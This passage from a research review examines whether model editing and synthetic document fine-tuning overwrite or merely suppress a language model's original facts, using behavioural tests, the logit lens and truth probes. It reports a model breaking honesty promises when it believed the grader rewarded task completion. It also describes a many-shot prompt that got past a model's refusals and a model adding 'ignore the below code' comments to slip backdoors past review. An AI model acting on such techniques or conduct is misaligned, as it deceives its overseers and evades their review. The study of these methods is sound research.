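SCR keeps the new facts in a separate text store and puts the relevant ones into the prompt. The model still failed on more than half of the dependent questions, so a substantial share of the failures can't come from leftover knowledge in the weights. But ROME and AlphaEdit did much worse than SCR, and AlphaEdit barely improved on the unedited model.

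In individual cases, Ren and colleagues found that an edit could make the model produce the correct next token, but that its reasoning then often returned to outdated knowledge. This is the closest their study comes to showing resurfacing, although the case analysis doesn't establish how common it is. Other traces contained plausible but invented explanations, or ignored the question. Repeated editing caused a different kind of failure. After 100 successive edits with ROME or RECT, the model's accuracy on mathematical problems was almost zero, whereas AlphaEdit left it nearly unchanged.

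*CRANE* examines whole traces from models that answer questions about images. Its main score, Grounded Success, requires the right final answer and a trace that bases the answer on the edit. In the case mentioned earlier, where the trace rejects the edit, the image shows the Central Library of UNAM, a university in Mexico City, and the edit changes the institution to Brasenose College, Oxford.

With IKE, the reasoning model Vision-R1 reached 57.2% Grounded Success on a new photograph of the same subject when the image was compatible with the edit, but 10.8% when the image conflicted with it. LLaVA-1.5, which writes no trace, scored 99.7% and 92.3%. Explicit reasoning may make a model more likely to reject a new answer, but the models also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the trace. IKE never changes the weights, so a rejected edit doesn't show what weights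 retain after editing. Some of the images also contain the original name as printed text, which the model can read, as it could read "Biden" in a prefix.

After fine-tuning, none of Vision-R1's outputs kept the expected trace format, so there was almost nothing to inspect. Fine-tuning worked better on multi-hop questions in Qwen2.5-VL, which doesn't normally write traces. When the image contradicted the edit, the model used the edited subject as a middle step in 62.5% of cases and fell back on what the image showed in 26%.

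*CRANE* also introduces a method that retrieves the relevant edit for each question and trains the model to rely on it over the image. On the same type of question, the model trained this way used the edited subject as a middle step in 96.9% of cases and relied on the image in 1.7%, but its final answer was correct in only 40.8%. More than half of the chains therefore used the edited subject and still ended in a wrong answer. Scoring only the final answers would have counted all of these as failures of the edit.

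## Challenging beliefs implanted by synthetic documents

Baser and colleagues got an edited model to give its original answer, Hogwarts, again by using facts about Harry Potter's friends that the edit had not changed. Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) can change many of these related facts too. If original answers return mainly through related facts, they should return less often after SDF than after an edit.

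### From one description to 40,000 documents

Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, set out the procedure that Slocum and colleagues later refined. They say that a model believes a claim if it behaves consistently with the claim in a wide range of contexts, and they leave open whether language models have beliefs in any fuller sense. One false claim they use is that cakes bake at 450 °F, when the usual temperature is 350 °F. A researcher describes a world in which this is true, and a language model then picks out the key facts, lists types of document that might mention each one, comes up with several ideas for each type, and writes the documents.

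Slocum and colleagues also put the same short marker at the top of every document. Like the web pages in the training mixture, the marker is meant to keep the model from bringing up the claim unprompted. One model trained on documents about Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, mentioned the drug when asked how to choose a career in healthcare policy. Training ignores errors on the marker itself, so the model learns to produce the claim after the marker and becomes less likely to bring it up elsewhere.

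The 40,000 documents for each claim average about 500 tokens, or 20 million tokens in all, and cost roughly $80 to generate. The training uses LoRA, a method that replaces a weight matrix W with

W′ = W + BA

where B and A are two thin matrices and only they change during training. W still holds what pretraining put there. But the model computes with the sum, and BA could in principle cancel whatever W encodes about baking, so an untouched W doesn't settle whether the original answer survives.

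Wang and colleagues first reported that revising the documents greatly strengthened belief. They later found that a bug had kept the description from the model writing the first drafts, so some drafts contradicted it. With the bug fixed, revision helped only modestly. Slocum and colleagues also found that consistency with the description and plain statements of the claim mattered most, while realism mattered little. When they labeled every document as synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false, the label weakened belief in only the least plausible claims.

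Variety among the documents affects how well a model can apply the implanted claim. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied how many different prompts were used to generate them. At one extreme, all the documents were paraphrases of the description. Models trained on these paraphrases did about as well as the others on direct questions about the claim, but much worse when they had to apply it to something else. A model can therefore score well on direct questions even if the new answer is barely connected to anything else it has learned.

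### Plausible and implausible claims

The main experiments in *Believe It or Not* implant 24 false claims, usually one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. Slocum and colleagues sorted the claims by how strongly they conflict with what the model learned in pretraining:

| Class | Example | What pretraining taught |
|---|---|---|
| After the knowledge cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025 | Nothing, since the event is later than the training text |
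| Before the knowledge cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | A recent event that the claim contradicts |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge that conflicts with the claim on inspection |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science that plainly rules the claim out |

Claims about events after the cutoff have no original answer to resurface, so they serve as a rough control for how firmly a model keeps to an implanted claim. The control is imperfect because even the unedited model often favoured the false version. Slocum and colleagues had picked surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad government in Syria, so a version in which the event hadn't happened seemed more likely.

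They compared SDF with two other methods. For prompting, Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 20 system prompts designed to convince the model of the claim, and they kept the most effective. For AlphaEdit, they broke the description into single-sentence facts and had a language model turn each into an edit of one object, such as changing 350 °F to 450 °F. AlphaEdit suits short triples, and many of these sentences did not fit that form. A fact such as the 52–48 result of a vote needs enough words to identify the vote, but extra words make the key that AlphaEdit computes less precise. More edits per claim did not consistently help. AlphaEdit's poor results thus partly reflect the difficulty of breaking a long story into triples.

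### Using a claim that nobody asked about

Belief depth has three parts. Researchers can measure generality (how widely the model applies the claim) and robustness (how well it defends the claim) from the model's replies. Measuring the third, internal representation, requires tools that read the model's hidden states.

Slocum and colleagues tested in three ways whether the new answer generalized. For the baking claim, they asked the model to write code for a smart oven, to advise a commercial bakery on temperature-related safety rules, and to estimate a bakery's budget for maintaining equipment, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Claude 4 Sonnet then judged whether each reply fitted the new answer or the original better.

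The score excludes replies that the judge found ambiguous. In a hypothetical set of 100 replies, if 45 fit the new answer, 5 fit the original and 50 fit neither, the model scores 90%, although half its replies show no sign of the claim.

In most of these tests, the SDF models and the prompted models applied the implanted claims, while the models edited with AlphaEdit mostly did not. Egregious claims were the main exception. One false claim held that traders unconsciously set their orders at prices related to the Fibonacci sequence. When asked to estimate the tuition income of graduate programmes in behavioural finance, the SDF model cited the invented research behind the claim and estimated $66 million. The AlphaEdit model never mentioned the claim and estimated $23.4 million. But the prompted model mentioned it and still estimated $23 million, so a different total is weak evidence that a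 model has taken up the claim.

The prompted model is the more important comparison. It did about as well as the SDF models, even though its weights are unchanged and still contain the original answer, as in a model edited with IKE. Good generality is therefore not evidence that the original answer is gone.

When Slocum and colleagues translated open questions about the claims into Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, the SDF models favoured the implanted claims as often as they did in English, even though they had seen only English documents. By contrast, English edits made with MEMIT and AlphaEdit often failed in Chinese or Hindi. The SDF result counts against the idea that a separate original answer survives in each language and returns when the question is translated. But the prompted models did equally well here too, so the result doesn't show that the original answer had been erased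 in any language.

### Scrutiny, critique and debate

To test robustness, Slocum and colleagues began by asking ordinary open questions about each claim. They then repeated the questions under three kinds of pressure:

- A system message told the model that it had just learned something false and should answer from common sense and first principles.
- The model received a text that asserted the claim, with an instruction to find what was false in it, and then had to answer the question again.
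- Claude 4 Sonnet argued against the claim for four turns, pointing out contradictions that followed from it.

The warning lowered the SDF models' scores only slightly and the prompted models' scores substantially. One claim concerned an August 2022 vote in Kansas on removing abortion rights from the state constitution. Voters rejected the change, but the documents said it had passed by 52% to 48%. After the warning, the SDF model still answered that it had passed, while the prompted model and the AlphaEdit model correctly answered that voters had rejected it. The prompted model, whose weights had not been changed, returned to its original answer. In the AlphaEdit model, the edits may never have taken effect.

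In the critique test, the researchers told the model that another language model with false beliefs had written the text. The SDF model for the Kansas claim objected only to a detail, whether a six-week abortion ban was still blocked, and did not question the result of the vote. Across the claims, SDF models usually failed to find the falsehood unless the claim was among the least plausible. They found somewhat more falsehoods when told that another model had written the text than when told that they had written it themselves.

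During the debates, the SDF models mostly kept to the claim, many of them arguing back with supporting details from the description, while the prompted models often gave it up. When Slocum and colleagues confronted the SDF models with outside facts that contradicted a claim, the models often replied that the matter required a nuanced understanding and accepted both the facts and the claim. Surrounding a question with up to ten unrelated provocative clauses also made no difference. A single sentence from CHED could make many of MEMIT's edits fail, but those sentences were related to the original answer, and these clauses were not.

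One kind of context did bring the original answer back. Slocum and colleagues set up a fictional agent whose web search had returned a full account of the true version, and belief in the implanted claims dropped substantially. They also ran the reverse test, giving the unedited model a search result with the false version. It moved towards the false version by a comparable amount for most classes of claim. The drop in the SDF models is therefore about what one would expect if models defer to an authoritative document, whatever their weights encode. Few other tests of resurfacing include such a control.

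Wang and colleagues taught Claude 3.5 Haiku false instructions on dangerous topics, such as making a Molotov cocktail, and then used a prompt of 400 examples to get past its refusals. The model almost always gave the false instructions. However, the original instructions could still be in the weights. The prompt targets the model's willingness to answer, so a model that stopped refusing would still give the false instructions if they were more probable than the originals.

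### Where the original answer returns

Inverse-cube gravity is the clearest case of an implanted claim that fails under challenge. Gravity weakens with the square of distance, so doubling the distance cuts the pull to a quarter. Under an inverse-cube law, it would fall to an eighth. Wang and colleagues trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents asserting the cube law, and the model then used that law to solve a physics problem. But when they showed it descriptions of both laws side by side and asked which was more likely to be true, it chose the square law. Slocum and colleagues found the same pattern in Llama, which after training used the cube law in problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text.

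The original answer could have resurfaced here in two ways. The model may still encode the square law, which appears countless times in pretraining text. Or it may infer that the cube law can't be right. Under an inverse cube law, a planet nudged from its circular orbit would spiral into the Sun or drift away for good, and the model learned in pretraining that the planets have circled the Sun for billions of years. The synthetic documents can't replace everything in physics that depends on the square law. A model that had learned the rest of astronomy but never the square law might therefore also reject the cube law, which is the Harry Potter problem on a larger scale.

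A model can act on a claim that it rejects on reflection. Wang and colleagues implanted the claim that human reviewers always skip code that follows a comment such as "ignore the below code". When they then instructed the model to hide backdoors (deliberate security holes) in its code, it sometimes added such comments, as if to avoid review. Yet it almost never chose the false claim in the side-by-side comparison. If the researchers had tested only the model's coding, they would have concluded that it believed the claim.

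Slocum and colleagues also tried to predict which claims would take hold. They measured the probability that the unedited model assigned to the false option in a two-way choice against the true one. This probability accounted for nearly 60% of the variation between claims on most of their tests. The model's rating of a claim's plausibility from 1 to 10 was a weaker predictor.

The prediction fits the idea that a strong original answer competes with the new one and resurfaces when the model is challenged. It also fits the other route, because the facts a model knows most firmly tend to be those that many others depend on. To distinguish the two explanations, a researcher could implant false versions of a famous but isolated fact, such as the year of a well-known song, and of an obscure fact with many consequences. If the song's original year kept returning, competition in memory would be the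 better explanation.

### Longer reasoning

If a challenge works by prompting the model to notice contradictions, more time to reason should help. Slocum and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-32B, a model that writes out its reasoning, and six implanted claims: two egregious, two subtle and two about events before the cutoff. They varied the amount of reasoning in four ways: asking for 0, 2, 10 or 30 steps; asking for increasingly rigorous analysis; telling the model to think for between five seconds and a working day; and forcing an exact number of reasoning tokens by cutting traces short or preventing them from ending. Each time, they told the model to question its knowledge and look for contradictions.

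None of the four methods consistently reduced belief in the implanted claims within about 1,200 tokens of reasoning, after which the model mostly repeated itself. At most 10% of traces began in line with the implanted claim and ended with the original answer, or the reverse. These switches usually went towards the truth on egregious claims and towards the implanted version on plausible ones.

In one reasoning trace about cakes, the model wrote, unprompted, that 350 °F, the original answer, is common advice, and then settled on 450 °F. This is only weak evidence that the original answer remained recoverable after SDF, because the documents promoting 450 °F may well have mentioned 350 °F as a common mistake.

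The test is also limited, because reasoning models now often write far more than 1,200 tokens on a hard question. Slocum and colleagues suggest that current training gives models little reason to question firmly held facts, so a model trained to do so might behave differently. Other results suggest that the implanted beliefs are robust. Larger models adopted them at least as well as smaller ones, and teaching a model about SDF beforehand, by training it on 40,000 paraphrases of the post by Wang and colleagues, did not protect it.

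### Claims that appear only in direct questions

Researchers who used SDF in 2026 to prepare models for safety tests found that a model would state the implanted claim correctly when asked about it, then carry out a related task as if it had never learned it. In response, some removed the marker and the web pages that make an SDF model less likely to bring up the claim, wrote documents about situations close to the planned test, or put the test's own prompts in front of the training documents. They also trained for several passes on a smaller set of longer documents.

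These changes can make a claim easier to bring out, but they can also make the test less informative. If the documents describe the task used in the test, a model that applies the claim there is mostly recalling something close to its training text, which is little evidence that it can generalize. Some of the altered recipes also harmed the models, whose replies drifted into text that read like stray documents.

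A missing effect on a task does not show that the original answer has returned. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) used SDF to give copies of OpenAI's o3 opposite beliefs about whether the automated grader in training rewarded honesty or finishing the task. They then set tasks in which the model had promised to be honest but could finish only by breaking the promise. A copy from late in o3's training broke its promise 87% of the time when taught that the grader rewarded task completion, and 9% when taught that it rewarded honesty. For a copy from earlier in training, the figures were 40% and 24%.

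Højmark and colleagues explain the smaller gap by saying that the earlier copy gave less weight to the grader. If they are right, an implanted claim can change one model's behaviour much more than another's solely because the models use it differently. A weak effect on a downstream task may therefore mean that the model never adopted the claim, that the claim isn't salient enough, or that it has no bearing on how the model decides what to do.

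### Claims supplied in the prompt

In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to make SDF more efficient by training a single model on documents covering up to ten thousand false claims, instead of one model per claim. They put the relevant claim in a tagged field before each document, aiming for a model that would adopt any new claim placed there. This method, which they call prompt-conditioned SDF, provides a useful comparison for SDF.

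For a claim outside the training set, this model never saw a document that contradicted the original answer, so what it learned about the claim in pretraining should still be there, apart from any general effects of the training. The model is close to a known case of suppression, and its results show which tests a model can pass when its original knowledge is only suppressed.

Their measure, belief rate, counts a reply only if the model acts on the claim without citing the prompt as its source. On simple questions about new claims, Qwen3-8B's belief rate rose from 0.09 before training to 0.65 after training on 100 claims and 0.86 after 10,000. The new claims came from the same generator as the training claims, which probably made the task easier. On questions about consequences and on Fermi estimates, the prompt-conditioned model came close to models trained on the claim in question with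 ordinary SDF, except on events after the knowledge cutoff. On downstream tasks, it cited the prompt much more often.

The two methods differed more clearly when the user challenged the model's answer, first asking whether it was sure and then saying that authoritative sources contradicted it. The prompt-conditioned model resisted better than an untrained model with the claim in its prompt, but it gave in more often than models trained on the claim itself. Ordinary SDF also did better on questions that assumed the true version.

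Sutradhar and Roger then used reinforcement learning to reward replies that followed the claim without mentioning the field. This raised the belief rate under push-back, though not to the level of SDF, and slightly lowered it on questions that assumed the true version. They warn that training against one of their measures makes it harder to trust. The same warning applies to any recipe whose designers tune it on the tests they later use to evaluate it, including the original SDF recipe, which Slocum and colleagues refined on Llama 3.3.

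The study also found that ordinary SDF impairs a model's ability to tell real things from fictional ones, such as Hogwarts, or newly invented ones. Sutradhar and Roger measured this ability by the probability the model assigned to "real" for 24 entities of each kind. Prompt-conditioned SDF kept most of the gap between real and unreal entities, while ordinary SDF lost it. An SDF model may therefore hold firmly to an implanted claim partly because it has become more willing to treat invented things as real in general, even if it still retains the original answer.

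### Replacement or trained insistence

Resistance to challenge helps rule out the possibility that a model is merely playing along with a claim, because a model that plays along tends to drop the claim under pressure. Slocum and colleagues instructed an unedited model to pretend that a false claim was true, and it did well on ordinary questions but poorly when told to scrutinise its reasoning. In scenarios where a false answer would cause real harm, it also abandoned subtle claims and claims about past events far more often than the SDF models did. Training can produce the same shallow result. When they trained a model on conversations in which a system message called the claim false and told it to pretend otherwise, the model no longer held to the claim once the message was removed.

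Even if a model resists these challenges, its weights may still encode the original answer. In the toy calculation for the presidential edit, the push towards Trump shrank as the prompt moved away from the edited one. Suppose instead that SDF adds 5 to Trump's logit on every prompt, while other parts of the model still add 2 to Biden's. Trump then has a probability of about 95% on every prompt. If a challenge adds 1 to Biden's logit, Trump still has about 88%, and Biden becomes the more likely answer only if the challenge adds more than 3. A second model that adds 3 to Trump's logit and nothing to Biden's would give the same probabilities on all these prompts, with or without the challenge, although only the first model still encodes Biden.

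The training text makes a model especially likely to insist on the implanted claim. The documents argue for the claim, supply evidence and invent authorities, so the model learns both the claim and how to defend it. When an SDF model answers an objection with a detail from the description, the simplest explanation is that it was trained on thousands of texts that do the same. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?*, which replicates some of Wang and colleagues' results, challenges the whole approach. It argues that language models have loose collections of belief-like tendencies rather than crisp beliefs that a test could read off, so measurement is the central problem. On that view, the model that used inverse-cube gravity in one setting and rejected it in another had no single answer for SDF to replace.

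Even if the model holds no crisp belief, though, behavioural tests could check whether an original fact was replaced by comparing it with one the model never knew. Researchers could match each overwritten claim with a similarly plausible one about an event after the model's training cutoff, then apply the same challenges to both. If the original answers returned more often than the true versions of the matched claims, that would suggest a remnant of the original knowledge. Wang and colleagues propose a harsher test, which they did not run, of whether the model can be trained to tell implanted claims from true ones.

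## Reading the original answer from internal states

A model trained on synthetic documents may consistently give the new answer even if its weights still encode the original one, so its replies alone can't show whether the original remains. Researchers have therefore examined the hidden states the model computes while producing a reply. They use the logit lens to decode hidden states into words, and truth probes to classify statements as true or false from their hidden states.

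### The logit lens

After its last layer, a model multiplies the hidden state by a matrix, W_U, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The product is the list of logits. The logit lens applies the same matrix to the hidden state after an earlier layer:

P(t | h(l)) = softmax(W_U h(l)) at token t

The result is the probability the model would give token t if the remaining layers added nothing. Because every layer adds to the same running sum, an intermediate state is an unfinished version of the final one.

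Suppose a 32-layer model, edited to name Trump, reads "The President of the United States is". The table gives invented logits for three names at the last token, and the probabilities if these were the only possible answers:

| After layer | Logits: Trump, Biden, Obama | Probabilities: Trump, Biden, Obama |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0, 0, 0 | 33%, 33%, 33% |
| 18 | 1, 2, 0 | 24%, 67%, 9% |
| 24 | 4, 2.5, 0 | 81%, 18%, 1% |
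| 32 | 6, 2, 0 | 98%, 2%, 0% |

The model answers Trump, but Biden ranks first in its internal state after layer 18. This would happen if the model retrieved the original answer and later layers suppressed it. But a model that had learned from the start that Trump is president might show the same pattern, because it would also associate Biden, a former president and vice president, with the office.

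The lens can also miss an answer, because a middle layer may encode it in a form that W_U doesn't map to the right token. The tuned lens reduces this problem by learning a matrix and an offset for each layer that bring the layer's reading as close as possible to the model's final output. Answers of several tokens are also harder to read, since a single reading covers only the next token.

In *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023) used the lens to extract facts after attempts to delete them from a model, which to their knowledge nobody had done before. They used ROME and MEMIT to stop models such as GPT-J from giving a learned answer, then collected the most likely words at several intermediate layers. These often included the deleted answer, even though it had disappeared from the output. In a second version, they collected the words whose probability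 rose or fell most between neighbouring layers, since the probability of a suppressed answer should both rise and fall.

They counted an extraction as successful if the answer was among up to 20 candidates. That makes sense for privacy, because somebody with 20 possible phone numbers can try them all, but it is a loose test of whether a model still encodes a fact. A model that had no information about Danielle Darrieux could easily have "French" among its 20 most likely words when asked for her mother tongue.

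Patil and colleagues also changed the edit so that it flattened the lens's readings at intermediate layers. With ROME on CounterFact, the lens then almost never found the deleted answer. But when they sampled the model's replies to rephrased questions, the answer still appeared for more than a quarter of the facts. Failing to find the original answer with the lens on one prompt is therefore poor evidence that it is gone.

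*STEAM* (2025) also used the lens, but to follow the new answer. The probability of the edited answer rose sharply from the middle layers, which did not happen for the knowledge used for comparison. This suggests that the model reaches the new answer by a shortcut, but it gives little information about what happened to the original answer.

### Available but unused

Hidden states contain much more information than a model needs for its reply. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed images to three models that process images and text, and asked yes-or-no questions such as whether there was a blue sphere. Simple classifiers trained on the hidden states could identify the sphere's size and material, and the colours of other objects, with almost perfect accuracy, although these were irrelevant to the question. The logits for "yes" and "no" contained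 mostly information that affected the reply.

As Fedzechkina and colleagues point out, such classifiers measure whether information is available in a state, not whether the model uses it. The same is true of the logit lens. If "Biden" is readable after layer 18, later layers may override it or never use it. To find out, a researcher has to change the state and see whether the output changes.

### Swapping states between two prompts

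To find out why a context prefix brings the original answer back, Xie and colleagues ran an edited model on a prompt with and without the prefix. They then repeated the run without the prefix, but replaced one token's hidden state after one layer with the corresponding state from the prefixed run, and let the model finish.

Xie and colleagues swapped states at two positions. At the last token of the subject, swaps in early layers mainly made the new answer less likely. At the last token of the prompt, swaps in later layers had a larger effect and made the original answer more probable than the new one. They call this the reversal of the residual stream.

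Part of the late-layer result was unavoidable, because the last token's state after the final layer fully determines the next word. Swapping that state must therefore reproduce the output of the prefixed run, and Xie and colleagues had chosen facts for which a prefix brought the original answer back. The informative finding is that the reversal began in the later layers.

They used the logit lens to study the early effect. Between about layers 5 and 15 of LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, adding a prefix to the prompt made the new answer less probable at the subject's last token, but the original answer still ranked below it. So in these layers the prefix mainly weakened the new answer and did little to strengthen the original.

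### Feed-forward blocks and attention heads

To find out what adds the original answer in the later layers, Xie and colleagues decoded the vectors entering and leaving each feed-forward block and each attention part at the last token. The original answer was always less probable in a feed-forward block's output than in its input, but in some later attention parts it was much more probable in the output. They concluded that attention adds the original answer and feed-forward blocks do not.

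The conclusion about feed-forward blocks is weaker than it looks, because a block's output is added to the state it receives. Suppose Biden's logit leads Trump's by 2 in the state entering a block and by 0.5 in the vector the block adds. If Trump and Biden are the only possible answers, the state alone gives Biden a probability of 88% and the added vector alone gives him 62%, so the block appears to add nothing. But adding the two raises Biden's lead to 2.5 and his probability to 92%. Holmov and colleagues, who work with masks on the edited weights, argue that the feed-forward pathways still encode the original answer.

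The evidence on attention is stronger because Xie and colleagues also intervened. They set the output of certain late attention parts to zero, such as the one in layer 27 of LLaMA3-8B after a ROME edit, and then repeated the swaps. The original answer no longer overtook the new one.

Each attention part contains many heads, and each head separately selects which earlier tokens to draw information from and adds its own vector to the stream. Xie and colleagues decoded each head's vector with the logit lens and picked out the heads that gave the original answer a probability above 10%. They then ran the prefixed prompts with those heads switched off. The table gives the average probability of each answer, in per cent:

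| Model and edit | Original answer, all heads | Original answer, heads removed | New answer, all heads | New answer, heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B, ROME | 57.17 | 35.58 | 16.49 | 20.71 |
| LLaMA3-8B, MEMIT | 56.90 | 37.36 | 15.68 | 18.38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ROME | 57.83 | 36.52 | 11.84 | 17.57 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MEMIT | 57.54 | 32.40 | 12.21 | 26.08 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, ROME | 55.71 | 39.99 | 13.99 | 21.40 |
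| Qwen2.5-14B, MEMIT | 55.03 | 37.25 | 13.79 | 22.24 |

Removing the heads lowered the original answer's probability by 16 to 25 percentage points, so they contribute to its return. But on average the original answer remained more probable than the new one in every row, so other parts of the model must also support it. In most rows, much of the lost probability went to neither answer. In LLaMA3-8B after ROME, for example, the original answer lost 21.59 points and the new one gained only 4.22.

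Xie and colleagues chose heads that favoured the original answer. To show that these heads have a special role, a researcher would also need to switch off the same number of other late heads for comparison, because switching off any part of a model can make its predictions less certain.

### Singular vectors

A head multiplies its input x by an output matrix, W. Xie and colleagues broke this matrix down further with singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of simple parts. The head's output is then

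z = W x = Σ σᵢ (vᵢ · x) uᵢ

where each uᵢ, a left singular vector, is a fixed direction in which the head can write, σᵢ is its strength, and vᵢ · x measures how far the current input calls for it. In the presidential case, one or more of these directions might push the output towards "Biden".

For each direction, they removed its term from the sum and measured how much the decoded probability of the original answer fell. They then decoded the sum of only the terms for the 5% or 10% of directions with the largest effect. In LLaMA3-8B edited with ROME, using 5% of the directions, the original answer was among the top five decoded tokens in 64.39% of cases for head 20 in layer 27, and the new answer in 4.55%. The pattern was about as strong for two heads in layer 31, but much weaker for head 27 in layer 23, where the original answer was among the top five in 6.06% of cases.

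This comparison is partly circular, because the directions were chosen for their effect on the original answer. A fair comparison would be to choose directions the same way for the new answer, or for a third answer of the same type, and test whether those decode just as well.

Removing the directions while the model runs gives better evidence. Removing 10% of them lowered the probability of the original answer by 8 to 13 percentage points across the three models and two editing methods. In LLaMA3-8B after ROME, it fell from 61.41% to 48.64%, while the new answer's probability rose from 16.12% to 22.65%. The directions therefore account for some of the effect, but less than the whole heads do.

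### Where the late heads get the name

ROME and MEMIT change only feed-forward matrices, so the late attention heads keep their pretrained weights. If one of a head's directions decodes to "Biden", the head can write his name. It would need that ability whether it recalls the name or copies it from the prefix, and all of Xie and colleagues' prefixes contain the original answer.

One of Xie and colleagues' own findings fits copying slightly better. According to Meng and colleagues, feed-forward blocks recall a fact at the subject's last token, and attention carries it to the end of the prompt. If the late heads were recalling Biden this way, his name should be prominent at the subject's last token, but Xie and colleagues found that the original answer ranked below the new one there in the early layers. This is weak evidence, because an answer can rank second and still be present.

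The tennis control for Michael Jordan's sport would work here too. A researcher could put "tennis" in the prefix instead of "basketball", then check whether the same heads write "tennis" just as strongly. The researcher could also check which tokens each head draws on. A head that takes the answer from "basketball" in the prefix is copying, while one that draws on Jordan's name may be recalling. This second check needs care, because earlier layers may have already copied the answer into the token a head draws on.

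Xie and colleagues ran one experiment in which copying from a written name is less likely. They trained LLaMA3.2-3B-Instruct to forget facts about 50 subjects by reversing the usual training to make the correct text less probable. For questions the model then refused to answer, they searched for a suffix that would make it give the original answer. This left 50 questions about 26 subjects. The active heads were again mostly in late layers, and removing the most important 10% of their directions lowered the probability of the original answer from 53.95% to 28.97%.

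A suffix found by search usually looks like a random string, so it need not contain the answer. But because the search targets that particular answer, it might find a string that would produce it even in a model that never learned the fact. To check for this, a researcher could search for suffixes that elicit a false answer of the same kind. If those were just as easy to find, the experiment would provide little evidence about what remained in the weights.

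### Truth probes

The logit lens needs a particular word to look for. A truth probe instead classifies a whole statement. Researchers run many true and false statements through a model, record the hidden state at the last token of each, and fit a vector w and a number b so that

P(true | h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

is high for true statements and low for false ones. If w·h + b is 2, the probability is about 88%, and if it is −2, about 12%. The probe is linear because it adds up the numbers in the hidden state, each with a fixed weight. It therefore amounts to one direction in the space of hidden states.

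Slocum and colleagues used truth probes to measure internal representation, the third part of belief depth. They trained the probes on layer 35 of each edited Llama 3.3 70B model, using 200 true and false answers to general-knowledge questions unrelated to the implanted claims, and checked that they worked on other sets of simple statements. They then turned each multiple-choice question about a claim into two statements, one ending in the original answer and one in the new answer. For the baking claim, one would say that cakes bake at 350 °F and the other at 450 °F. They counted a success when the probe classed the new answer as true and the original as false.

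SDF succeeded for most claims, but not for the most egregious ones, such as inverse-cube gravity. Prompting also scored highly, even though it leaves the weights unchanged, so a model could pass this test with its original answer only suppressed. The probe may track what the model currently treats as true, which a prompt can change, rather than what its weights would support without the prompt.

A truth probe also doesn't recover the original answer, because the tester writes "350 °F" into the statement and the probe only classifies that statement as true or false. A model that had never learned the usual baking temperature, but had read 40,000 documents giving 450 °F, should also classify 350 °F as false.

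### Adversarial probes

Slocum and colleagues then ran a stricter test, using what they call adversarial probes. A standard probe looks for the usual difference between true and false statements, but an implanted claim may differ from real knowledge in some other way. They therefore trained probes on implanted claims, labelled by whether they were really true, to see whether any single direction could separate the false ones from real knowledge.

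The researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in one copy of the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, and also tested 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained each probe on the layer 15 states for 59 of these 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one. A claim goes undetected if the probes trained on the other topics don't classify it as false.

The probes used directions in the model's hidden states to distinguish most of the false claims from genuine knowledge. They missed only the most plausible claims implanted by SDF: all of those about events after the model's knowledge cutoff, and three of the five conceivable but false claims about earlier events.

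The claims about events after the cutoff again serve as a rough control for facts the model never knew. The probes failed to detect them, which shows that SDF can make a new claim look like ordinary knowledge to a linear probe when nothing contradicts it. The three claims about events before the cutoff are more interesting because the model had probably learned something that contradicted them, yet the probes found no usable trace of the original answers. This is the closest the test comes to evidence that SDF replaced those answers, but the sample is small, and a probe that looks for one general direction could miss traces specific to a single fact.

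Detection does not prove suppression either. Slocum and colleagues point out that a probe may respond to something other than falsehood, such as the wording of the synthetic documents, so they included 20 implanted claims that were true. A probe that had only learned to recognise synthetic text would wrongly class these as false. When they left the true implanted claims out of the training, the probes detected more of the false claims about events before the cutoff, so some of the apparent separation probably came from style or the training process.

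The true claims don't remove every difference. Slocum and colleagues examined what one adversarial probe had learned with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks hidden states down into many features that people can often interpret. The probe relied on features linked to truth and falsehood, but also on features for hypothetical scenarios and for how normal a text seems. The synthetic documents also used words expressing surprise far more often than ordinary web pages did. When the researchers asked SDF models whether they had any surprising beliefs, the models' answers often included the implanted claim. A probe could therefore class a claim as false because documents had presented it as unexpected, even if the model no longer encoded the original answer.

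Training can also make a topic stand out in a model's hidden states for unrelated text. Slocum and colleagues ran 2,000 passages of web text through the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B before and after a basic form of SDF without safeguards against overuse. They averaged the change in the hidden states and decoded it into words. Many of these words were related to the implanted claim, although the passages were not. Mixing ordinary web pages into the training data reduced the effect. A probe that detected this trace would separate implanted claims from older knowledge without showing anything about the original answer.

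A better control would match true and false claims on how surprising their documents make them sound, how often they appear in training and how late in training they appear. If a probe still detected the false ones, their conflict with the model's other knowledge would be a more likely explanation. But the conflict could be with related facts rather than the original answer, as may be the case for inverse-cube gravity.

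### Facts that no model can have learned

The most direct control for any reading of a model's internal states is a model trained from scratch without the fact. Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, note that this is too expensive for most researchers and use questions about invented people as a substitute. They compared 96 questions about Harry Potter with 100 about fictitious authors from a test dataset. None of the ten models they tested answered any of the questions about the fictitious authors correctly.

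For each question q they made an anonymised version, which keeps the wording but removes the identity of the subject, and computed

Δv = h(q) − h(anonymised q)

where h is the hidden state at a chosen layer, averaged over the tokens. Subtracting the anonymised version removes much of what comes from the form of the question, so what remains is mostly what the model associates with the subject. For Harry Potter the vectors pointed in similar directions, and for the invented authors they scattered. The difference appeared in all ten models. Peleg and colleagues chose the layer with the clearest separation for each measure, which flatters the result, but they report that a fixed layer about four fifths of the way through the model did equally well.

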